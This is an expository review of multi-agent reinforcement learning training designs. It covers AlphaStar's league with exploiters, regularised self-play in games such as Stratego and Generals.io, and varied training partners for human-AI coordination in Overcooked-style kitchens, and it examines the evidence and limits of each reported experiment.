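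DeepMind's StarCraft league had three types of agent. StarCraft has three races, which are playable sides with their own units, and for each race the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Main agents were trained to beat the whole league, main exploiters to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. DeepMind kept adding frozen copies of all 12 agents to the league.

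| Agent | Training opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% PFSP over all past players, 15% PFSP over past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against past ones if it wins under 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
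| League exploiter | PFSP over all past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or troublesome exploiters, it plays that 15% of its games against current main agents. Main exploiters that are losing badly face past opponents, chosen by the $x(1-x)$ weighting, so they can work up to the current main agents in stages. The resets make exploiters look for a new weakness instead of refining an old one.

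Vinyals and colleagues searched part of the league for rock-paper-scissors cycles, trios in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. An exploiter could beat a main agent and still lose to players that the main agent beat easily.

The researchers tested the design in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. They measured strength by Elo, a rating in which a higher number predicts more wins. They also calculated how well each league's best mixture of members would score against another league's best mixture, a measure called relative population performance.

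| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

By the paper's rating formula, the gain of 284 points means winning about 76% of games against the version without exploiters. This is the best-known evidence for the exploiter position, but it has two limitations. The opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 early league exploiters, and the full league had already trained against agents like these. The version without exploiters also had no weak or randomly behaving agents in their place, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of exploiting from the effect of variety.

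A second experiment used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. To detect forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| All past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
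| Half current version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

PFSP's 130-point advantage over even sampling supports the complaint that even sampling wastes games. Playing against the current version increased strength much more. Including past versions in pure self-play added only 21 points, but it raised the lowest win rate from 46% to 71%. Past versions therefore helped mainly by keeping the agent from forgetting how to beat them, and even sampling did this almost as well as PFSP.

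Human data made a larger difference than either design choice. All agents in the league started by imitating recorded games between people, and training kept penalising them for departing too far from human habits. The version with only main agents had an Elo of 1,540 with human data and 149 without it, below the 418 of StarCraft's own "very easy" bot. AlphaStar's exploiters began with a broad repertoire of human strategies, so they did not have to invent them.

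### Exploiters that cannot keep up

Exploiters also take a lot of computing power to create, while random opponents take almost none. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 agents were exploiters, and each of the 12 trained on the same amount of hardware for 44 days, so three-quarters of the computing power went to agents that DeepMind never meant to enter in matches against people.

As training went on, AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. But an exploiter can also fail because it is a poor attacker. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained against AlphaZero may have failed for this reason. Later work with StarCraft favours this second explanation, and Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as an early attack with Photon Cannons.

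Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent with far less computing power. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed, so giving each exploiter as many steps between resets as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per reset. With fewer steps, exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never stopped training, and the gap grew. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks.

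Han and colleagues changed the networks that exploiters start from. Some began with networks tuned to imitate one human strategy, such as attacking with flying units or sending workers to fight. Others could inherit the network of an earlier exploiter. In the final league, these exploiters started from an earlier one that currently won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, or from their imitation networks if there was none.

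The win-rate limits were meant to select exploiters that are slightly weaker than the main agent but can still exploit one of its weaknesses. When exploiters always inherited from the most successful predecessor, several strong ones with similar strategies could enter the league in quick succession and disrupt the main agent's training. An opponent that loses most of its games can therefore be more useful than a stronger one.

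In week-long tests, the new exploiters made the league as a whole only slightly stronger than the rebuilt AlphaStar league, but they clearly improved the main agents. Han and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of strategies the main agents faced. Their evidence supports both exploiters and strategic variety but does not separate their effects.

At the games company Ubisoft, researchers tried to make exploiters learn faster. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the fact that an exploiter's target is a frozen network whose contents they can read. In many reinforcement learning systems, an agent estimates how well each available action will turn out. In a zero-sum game, a position that looks bad to the main agent should be good for the exploiter. The exploiter's reward after moving to a new position $s'$ is therefore

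$$R-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q(s',a).$$

Here $R$ is the game's ordinary reward, which is usually zero until someone wins, and $Q(s',a)$ is the main agent's estimate of its own future score if it takes action $a$. The number $\gamma$, just below 1, discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how much the exploiter relies on the estimate. The exploiter thus learns after every move, not just at the end of the game, whether it has lowered the main agent's estimate of its future score.

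The main agent's estimates may be wrong, particularly in the unfamiliar positions where an exploiter would hope to find weaknesses. Bairamian and colleagues therefore keep $\alpha$, the weight on these estimates, small. In Connect 4, they trained an agent that relied entirely on the estimates of an opponent that looked only three moves ahead. The agent ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. An exploiter that gave the same estimates a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than one that used only wins and losses.

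The researchers then ran small leagues in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. In each of three 24-hour runs, the new method produced 11 exploiters that beat the current main agent at least 85% of the time. Exploiters with hand-designed rewards for hitting the opponent or avoiding hits produced nine at best, and ordinary exploiters produced fewer. The main agent from the new league's best run won between 66% and 80% of its duels against the best main agents from the other leagues. This shows that faster exploiters can produce a stronger agent, but none of these agents was tested against a new attacker.

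Another remedy is to give each new exploiter a particular human strategy to follow. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, where they also found that exploiters in a rebuilt AlphaStar league lost their effect late in training. Some exploiters started from the main agent's network and refined a strategy that the main agent often won with. Others started from the imitation network and practised strategies that the main agent carried out badly.

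This experiment comes closer than DeepMind's to separating the effect of targeted opponents from that of varied ones, because Huang and colleagues also tried assigning the strategies at random. After five days, they recorded each main agent's lowest win rate against any main agent from the other versions. It was 6% with AlphaStar's exploiters. Assigning varied strategies at random raised it to 12%, and choosing them by the main agent's record raised it to 21%. Many of the strategies that the main agent carried out badly were ones that strong players seldom use, so the targeted method still relied partly on off-meta opponents.

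## The case for self-play without a pool

Pools and exploiters guard against the cycling that can arise when an agent trains only against the current copy of itself. Supporters of regularised self-play attribute this cycling to the learning rule. They argue that if a policy stays somewhat random and changes only a little at each update, it can settle near an equilibrium by playing itself, with no checkpoints, exploiters or weak opponents.

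### Why plain self-play cycles

Most self-play systems use policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it scores better than the alternatives. In rock-paper-scissors, the network therefore keeps moving towards the best reply to its current play, so it circles the equal mixture instead of approaching it. With fixed-size updates, each circle is wider than the last.

Entropy regularisation pulls a policy towards random play by rewarding its entropy during training. The entropy of a policy $\pi$ is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, which is 0 for a policy that always makes the same move and highest when all moves are equally likely. With this reward, the policy gives up a little of its score to stay random.

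Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a more general rule called magnetic mirror descent. It pulls the policy towards a chosen reference policy, the "magnet", and also limits the size of each update:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big].$$

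Here $q_t(a)$ is the average score of action $a$ against the current opponent, $\rho$ is the magnet and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull, and a larger $\eta$ allows bigger updates. If the magnet plays every action equally often, the pull has the same effect as an entropy bonus. The solution is

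$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Take a network that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, and let $\eta=1$. Against its copy, rock averages 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. With no pull ($\alpha=0$), the rule multiplies each probability by $e^{q}$ and rescales, which gives 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors. Exploitability rises from 0.25 to 0.30. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a uniform magnet, the rule also raises each product to the power ⅔, which evens them out. The new policy is 44% rock, 33% paper and 23% scissors, and exploitability falls to 0.20. Repeating the update widens the difference:

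| Updates | Favourite move, no pull | Exploitability, no pull | Exploitability, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper, 61% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 10 | Scissors, 69% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 15 | Rock, 83% | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 20 | Paper, 93% | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Rock-paper-scissors makes the method look better than it is, because the uniform magnet happens to be the equilibrium. In most games, a constant pull leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Sokota and colleagues proved that their rule approaches this equilibrium exponentially fast if the updates are small enough. The proof does not cover updating each decision separately, which is the natural version for neural networks, but that version also converged in their tests. To get closer to a Nash equilibrium, they either lowered $\alpha$ over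 time or let the magnet trail behind the current policy.

### Practice against one's own mistakes

Regularised self-play keeps a policy random, so the policy makes some bad moves that its copy has to answer. This gives the policy some of the practice that supporters of weak opponents want.

At a quantal response equilibrium with a uniform magnet, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$. In the odd-move game, the opponent still plays "odd" in about 13% of games at $\alpha=0.5$, slightly more often than when random opponents filled a fifth of the learner's games. The rate falls to 0.7% at $\alpha=0.2$ and to about two games per billion at $\alpha=0.05$.

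The noisy copy also returns to "odd" if the learner forgets the answer. If the learner began answering wrongly 80% of the time, an opponent at $\alpha=0.2$ would move towards playing "odd" in 95% of games. This happens only if the opponent still tries "odd" often enough to learn that it works, which it would not do at $\alpha=0.05$.

Unlike a random opponent, a noisy copy also usually replies correctly to the gamble G, so the learner would not come to rely on G.

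A noisy copy is even less likely than a random player to carry out a sustained plan. If a fairly strong policy gives each unusual move a 2% chance, it plays a given sequence of three such moves once in 125,000 attempts and a given sequence of ten about once in 10^17. Self-play can still discover a long plan if the first steps are rewarded on their own, because each update makes those steps more likely. If only the completed plan is rewarded, self-play will probably miss it, whereas an opponent built to follow the plan can expose the learner to it in every game.

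### Five games with exact exploitability

The strongest evidence for this position comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who compared seven learning algorithms on games small enough for exact calculation of exploitability. Earlier studies had mostly calculated it for miniature games such as Leduc poker, in which players can distinguish 936 situations.

| Game | Situations players can distinguish | Value to the first player |
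|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In phantom tic-tac-toe, the players cannot see each other's marks. In Dark Hex, they try to connect opposite sides of a nine-cell board without seeing each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in the ordinary versions of both games but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and bids on how many dice in total show a given face.

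Three of the algorithms were general-purpose policy-gradient methods running in self-play: magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and phasic policy gradient. The other four were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD. ESCHER builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks how much a player would have gained by acting differently. R-NaD is a more specialised form of regularised self-play.

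For every pairing of algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs of 10 million steps each. They then ran each of the five best combinations ten more times. In total, the 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

The policy-gradient methods did about equally well, and none of the four specialised algorithms outperformed them. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did badly in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and in abrupt Dark Hex. In ordinary Dark Hex, several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium in some runs but not others. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Head-to-head matches gave a similar ranking.

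In each of the four board games, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, where 1 is the maximum. Ten million steps may have been too few to train so many best responses, but allowing longer training for each one did not help.

The amount of entropy regularisation made a large difference. Policy-gradient methods did best with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier researchers who used those defaults may have concluded that self-play needed a pool when it only needed more randomness. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Sokota, a co-author, says the field had not done the engineering work needed to evaluate the algorithms rigorously.

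The winning methods were still quite exploitable. Against a trained attacker, the researchers' version of magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. A solver that stores the whole strategy in a table got below 0.002 in both games.

Rudolph and colleagues also note that four of their five games are rather alike and that all the algorithms seemed likely to keep improving after 10 million steps. They acknowledge that they used only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, which have dozens of successors.

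The study also included neither an AlphaStar-style league nor self-play with weak opponents added, so it did not directly test either of the main alternatives in the dispute over training pools. The nine-cell board is another limitation, because it leaves little room for the long, unusual plans that noise is unlikely to produce.

### Old checkpoints in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares self-play with a pool. In Big 2, four players race to get rid of their cards. Aalok Patwa trained agents with PPO for 320,000 games each, then tested them against three copies of the same opponent, which was a random player, a greedy player that always plays its weakest legal cards, or a stronger rule-based player. An agent only as good as its opponents would win 25% of its games.

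| Training opponents | Entropy bonus | Random | Greedy | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Yes | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Old checkpoints | Yes | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Rule-based player only | Yes | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Current policy | No | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |

Removing the entropy bonus lowered win rates more than switching to old checkpoints did. Without the bonus, the agent often chose one action more than 90% of the time, even when the best play was unclear. Doubling the bonus, which makes play more random, also lowered all three win rates.

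An agent trained only against the rule-based player did worse against that player than an agent trained through self-play. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent exposes the learner to too narrow a range of situations.

Self-play's advantage over training against checkpoints is only 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, and each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games. Luck in the test games alone could account for gaps of this size. A second learning algorithm also did better with self-play, by 3.7 to 6.1 points, which makes the result more credible. But training took 13 hours or less on a laptop, so the result may not hold for longer runs. Big 2 has four players, so even an equilibrium policy would not guarantee a minimum score if all three opponents changed their play.

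### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a much larger test of regularised self-play. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned by self-play with R-NaD. Training penalised the policy for departing from a reference policy until play settled, then made the settled policy the new reference. During matches, DeepNash dropped its least likely moves, because the randomness that helps in training can cause blunders.

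DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and more than 97% of its games against older Stratego programs that it had never trained against. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining players did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it won.

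The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games and earned money for each win or draw. The series therefore tests repeated play against a motivated expert. Even so, 20 games give a person far less opportunity to find a flaw than an opponent trained to exploit the program would have. Ataraxos also won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs, so it did well against weak opponents too.

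Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos's moves came from a network that trained against its current self, or a very recent version, with a pull towards random legal moves. The researchers weakened this pull over time. Weakening it too slowly limited how well the program played, while weakening it too fast brought quick early gains but left a nearly deterministic policy that learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

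Before each move, Ataraxos also searches ahead, using its own network to play both sides. In one test, the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's usual play. The program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without search, because the search had exploited quirks of Ataraxos's network that other opponents did not share.

Sokota and colleagues used more than self-play to prepare the program for unfamiliar opponents. They trained a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using only self-play games. Because people arrange and move their pieces differently from the program, the researchers also used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to help the network handle positions it had not seen.

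Regularised self-play has also worked in a real-time strategy game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent only against its current policy, with an entropy bonus and no human data. They used a uniformly random player only to test when to move on to harder starting positions. The agent led the public rankings for ten straight weeks and won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier agent that had trained with human games and a small population, losing the other game to a connection failure.

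For the final agent, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates instead of the latest weights. They expect this average to keep answers to opponents that the latest network no longer meets, as checkpoints do in a pool. Forgetting is a reasonable concern, since AlphaStar's agents forgot more when they trained without past versions. At the last measurement, the average was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest network, but this result came from games between the two, so it does not show whether the average retains the ability to beat unusual opponents.

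## The case from cooperation

Regularised self-play aims at an equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees each player at least the game's value on average. In these games, equilibrium policies from separate training runs also form an equilibrium when paired. Common-payoff games offer neither guarantee, so two agents that play perfectly together can score nothing when one of them gets a new partner.

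### Two landmarks

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) illustrates the problem with agents that have to meet at one of two landmarks. Suppose that meeting earns 10 points and missing each other earns nothing:

| | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes to B | 0 | 10 |

Both agents going to landmark A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to B. If half of self-play runs settle on A and half on B, every agent scores 10 with its own copy, but agents from separate runs average only 5 because half of the pairs never meet. An agent that chooses a landmark at random also averages 5, which is the most any agent can guarantee itself.

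Entropy regularisation doesn't solve this. At a temperature above 5, the pull towards random play keeps both agents choosing each landmark half the time, so they average a reward of 5 even when paired with copies of themselves. At a temperature of 2, agents in self-play drift towards one landmark and end up choosing it about 99% of the time, but which one is still random.

Now suppose the agents play ten rounds and can see where their partner went. An agent that starts at a random landmark and then goes wherever its partner went last averages 95 points out of 100 with any partner who always goes to the same place. If every training partner goes to A, training does not favor this policy, because always going to A earns 100. If half of them go to B, always going to A averages only 50, and copying the partner becomes the best response. A new partner improves the pool only if it requires a different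 response, so adding more partners who go to A would not help, however different their routes.

Copying can fail when both partners do it, because two copiers who start at different landmarks swap places every round and never meet. A learner that has practised only with stubborn partners may therefore fail with a partner that also adapts.

### Partners at three levels of skill

DeepMind's *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which adds weak partners to a pool of agents with different conventions. The researchers tested it in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a small kitchen. The chefs put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup for a shared reward.

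The method first trains 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights. It keeps three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the version that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished agent. A new agent then trains with all 96 frozen checkpoints as partners. Agents from separate runs learn different conventions, such as whether to pass the other chef on the left or the right. The earlier checkpoints add less skilled partners and require no extra training.

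To measure how much the weaker partners contributed, the researchers also trained an agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

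The last row has the same weakness as Singh's test with random players, because untrained agents were also in the training pool. The first row is better evidence, since the agent had never practised with an imitation of human play. Removing the checkpoints also shrank the pool from 96 partners to 32, but size does not explain the loss. An agent trained with only 12 partners of mixed skill, from four training runs, still delivered 8.4 soups with the imitation of human play, compared with 4.7 for the agent trained with 32 skilled partners.

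The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a changing selection of agents and earned ten cents per soup delivered. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, with an imitation of human play, or with only fully trained partners. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with imitated human play was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

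In the recordings, people often stood still, which fully trained self-play agents seldom do. This may explain the result, because an agent trained only with those agents had little practice at getting around someone in its way. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in every kitchen but one.

### Random actions and hidden preferences

Training 32 partners before the real training starts is expensive. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, avoid this with a method called E3T, which makes the partner by mixing random actions into the learner's own current policy:

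$$\pi_{\text{partner}}=\epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}}+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{learner}}.$$

This partner is a cooperative version of the opponent in Selten's theory, who plays well apart from occasional mistakes, but it makes mistakes much more often. Yan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 in most kitchens, so half of the partner's actions were random. E3T also trains a second network to predict the partner's next action from its last five actions, and gives this prediction to the learner.

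When paired with imitations of human players, E3T averaged 114 points, compared with 72 for Fictitious Co-Play and 66 for self-play. It took 1.9 hours to train, while Fictitious Co-Play took 7.6. Some of the gain in score came from the prediction network, which improved on self-play in all five kitchens even without the random actions. The random actions alone helped in four.

Yan and colleagues also had 20 people play 600 rounds, in which E3T did better than a more elaborate pool method. For the other methods, they reused human results from earlier papers, so those comparisons involve different people.

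Random actions also helped in a football drill with three attackers. Players trained by self-play scored in 79% of attempts with their own teammates but only 7% with teammates from other training runs. Adding random actions raised the rate with unfamiliar teammates to 49% and lowered the rate with their own only to 76%. However, each method had just three training runs, and the 49% has a standard error of 21 percentage points.

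In one kitchen, scores rose and then fell as randomness ($\epsilon$) increased. The best value was 0.3 for partners from other training methods and 0.5 for the imitation of human play. Yan and colleagues suggest that the value was higher for the imitation because it often does nothing and so needs less coordination.

The E3T paper also proves that preparing for the noisy partner lowers the learner's score with its original policy as a partner by at most $4\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the largest reward per step, $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the noisy partner's actions that are random, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, this limit is $40{,}000\,\alpha\epsilon$, while the highest possible score is only $100\,\alpha$. The guarantee is therefore useful only if fewer than one action in 400 is random, so the case for E3T rests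 on the experiments.

Weak checkpoints and random actions still leave out partners who are good at something the designers did not reward. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* warned that Fictitious Co-Play might produce poor partners when people approach a task in ways its reward does not capture. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found such a case in a kitchen where onions are close to the pot and tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is quicker to make, so every agent in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make it. When a partner cooked tomatoes, the agent trained with that pool added onions and spoiled the soup.

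Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, trains each partner on a private reward

$$R_w=w\cdot\phi,$$

where $\phi$ counts events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w$ is a random set of weights on them. One partner may love tomatoes, while another may dislike deliveries. The method discards near-duplicates, keeps the most varied partners and fills the other half of the pool with agents trained on the real reward. The learner also trains on the real reward and never sees its partner's weights.

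In the tomato kitchen, Yu and colleagues tested the agents with a script that only puts tomatoes in the pot. Hidden-utility self-play scored 278, while Fictitious Co-Play and two other pool methods scored between 16 and 23. The script was not in the training pool, but the researchers chose which events the hidden rewards could cover, and they included events involving tomatoes. A partner with a preference outside that list might have caused the same trouble as before.

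They also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. This result is not very informative, because all policies are equally good for a partner whose reward is always zero. The choice of events is what matters in practice.

Sixty volunteers then played in one of five kitchens. In a kitchen with many kinds of orders, teams with the new agent scored 383, compared with 317 to 324 for teams with the other agents, largely because the new agent used a pot that the others neglected. In the tomato kitchen, only the new agent ever correctly added a tomato to a half-filled pot. The advantage disappeared when people played the way the reward encouraged. With people who preferred onions, teams with the new agent scored 340 and teams with Fictitious Co-Play scored 344.

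### Competent partners with a blocked path

A partner can also be competent and unusual without having strange goals. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train partners that must complete the task while avoiding a chosen state of the game. If the usual route through the kitchen is blocked, for example, the partner has to find another. In State-Blocked Coordination, the reward for moving to a new state $s'$ is

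$$\tilde R = R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde S}\frac{1}{\lVert s'-\tilde s\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary shared reward, $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the new state gets closer to a blocked one, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A single network controls all of these partners and receives the list of blocked states as an input. The learner trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. It does not receive the list, and it is trained only on the ordinary reward.

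Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless. A chef who must stay away from the dishes, for instance, cannot deliver any soup. The method therefore estimates how much each blocked state costs, which is the gap between the expected score from the start of a normal game and from the start of a game with state $\tilde s$ blocked:

$$\Delta V(\tilde s)=V(s_0)-\tilde V(s_0,\tilde s),\qquad P(\tilde s)\propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s)}.$$

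$P(\tilde s)$ is the probability of choosing that state to block, and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose that blocking one state lowers the score by 1 point and blocking another lowers it by 4. At first the method picks them equally often. By the end, it picks the first state about 20 times as often as the second, so the learner meets a wide range of partners early on and mostly capable ones later.

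Kang and colleagues tested the method in a game where four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must spread out to four goals. The team earns 10 points for each step on which it covers all four, but only 5, 2 or 1 for covering three, two or one. A game lasts up to 100 steps. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and any of them would work as a convention.

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
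|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 990 | 77 |
| E3T | 990 | 131 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 982 | 957 |

The generative partner model from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) had outperformed Fictitious Co-Play with real people, but it scored 146 in cross-play. Almost every method had mastered the game with familiar teammates, so self-play scores did not predict the failures.

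Plain self-play's score of 77 is also lower than a simple clash of conventions would explain. If two agents blocked each other at one goal while the other two reached theirs, the team would earn 2 points a step, or nearly 200 in all. The agents seem to have stopped playing sensibly once their teammates did something unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, and their version of Fictitious Co-Play was weaker than DeepMind's. It used ten training runs instead of 32, so its finished agents could represent at most ten of the 24 assignments. Its earliest checkpoints came after 10 million training steps, so the pool had no untrained partners. The researchers also tuned their own method's settings for each game. A larger pool might have scored well above 236, though the number of runs needed to cover every convention grows quickly with the number of agents.

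State-Blocked Coordination takes its random actions and prediction network from E3T, so Kang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in the hardest Overcooked kitchen. The full method scored 168 in cross-play. Without the blocked partners it scored 38, close to the 32 of plain self-play, so random actions and prediction alone achieved little there. Without copies of the learner it scored 69. Practice with partners who keep to their own path was evidently not enough, much as in the example of the two copiers.

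Forty people then played one-minute games in five kitchens with agents trained by seven methods, without knowing which was which. Teams with State-Blocked Coordination agents scored highest in every kitchen. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agents also scored higher than rival agents when playing with people.

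### Partners who are too weak

Training with poor partners might teach the learner to do everything itself. Suppose a chef working alone delivers 4 soups per game. Two chefs who divide the work deliver 10, but a chef who does only half the job delivers none if the partner is useless. If a share $u$ of the training partners are useless and the learner cannot tell which ones, dividing the work averages $10(1-u)$ soups. Working alone is better once $u$ exceeds 60%, and the learner will then ignore capable partners too.

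An agent that recognises a useless partner can avoid this choice by working alone only when it has to. This is one reason to give agents a memory of the current game, as Fictitious Co-Play does, or the ability to predict their partner's next move. Even with this memory, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered 8.6 soups with untrained partners and only two more with the partner that imitated human play. It must have done much of the work itself with the untrained partners, and it may have left the human-like partner too little to do.

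*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) excludes the most extreme cases by defining the problem as working with teammates who can contribute to the task. The experiments support some limit of this kind. When Kang and colleagues chose blocked states evenly, without avoiding those that hurt performance, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 119.

In a kitchen that separates the chefs, one chef can reach only the ingredients and dishes, and the other only the pot and the delivery point. The learner cannot do the whole task alone, so a very random partner leaves it with hardly any reward to learn from. Yan and colleagues got their best result in that kitchen with no random actions.

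*PopGen* found the opposite failure in its own test of Fictitious Co-Play. The trained agent never put an onion in the pot. Of the subtasks it completed, 62% were taking soup out and 38% were serving it, and its team scored 0 with the least suitable test partner. In *PopGen*'s method, a language model describes different styles of play, such as only filling pots, and then writes a program for each. An agent trained with these partners divided its work almost evenly among the four subtasks and averaged 31 points with its least suitable partner. But the standard deviation over five runs was 45, so the improvement was very unreliable.

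The two versions of Fictitious Co-Play behaved so differently that implementation must matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues' version scored 1.5 to 2.4 times the best previously published results with the same imitations of human play. Rankings of these methods are therefore more reliable within a paper than between papers.

### Doubts about varied partners

Training with varied partners can also fail to bring a clear benefit. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) used a game in which two observers spot moving targets for two drones to chase. They compared self-play with a method that rotates teammates trained with three different learning algorithms, then tested both with a teammate trained with a fourth. Rotation averaged 174.5 points and self-play 129.4, but the standard deviations were 180 and 154, and they concluded that the difference was not significant.

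This conclusion is based on the overlap of the two standard deviations, which is not enough to establish it. With that much spread, a gap of 45 points would become statistically significant after roughly 110 independent games per method. The rotation method also used three times as many training steps in total, so even a real gain would have required more training.

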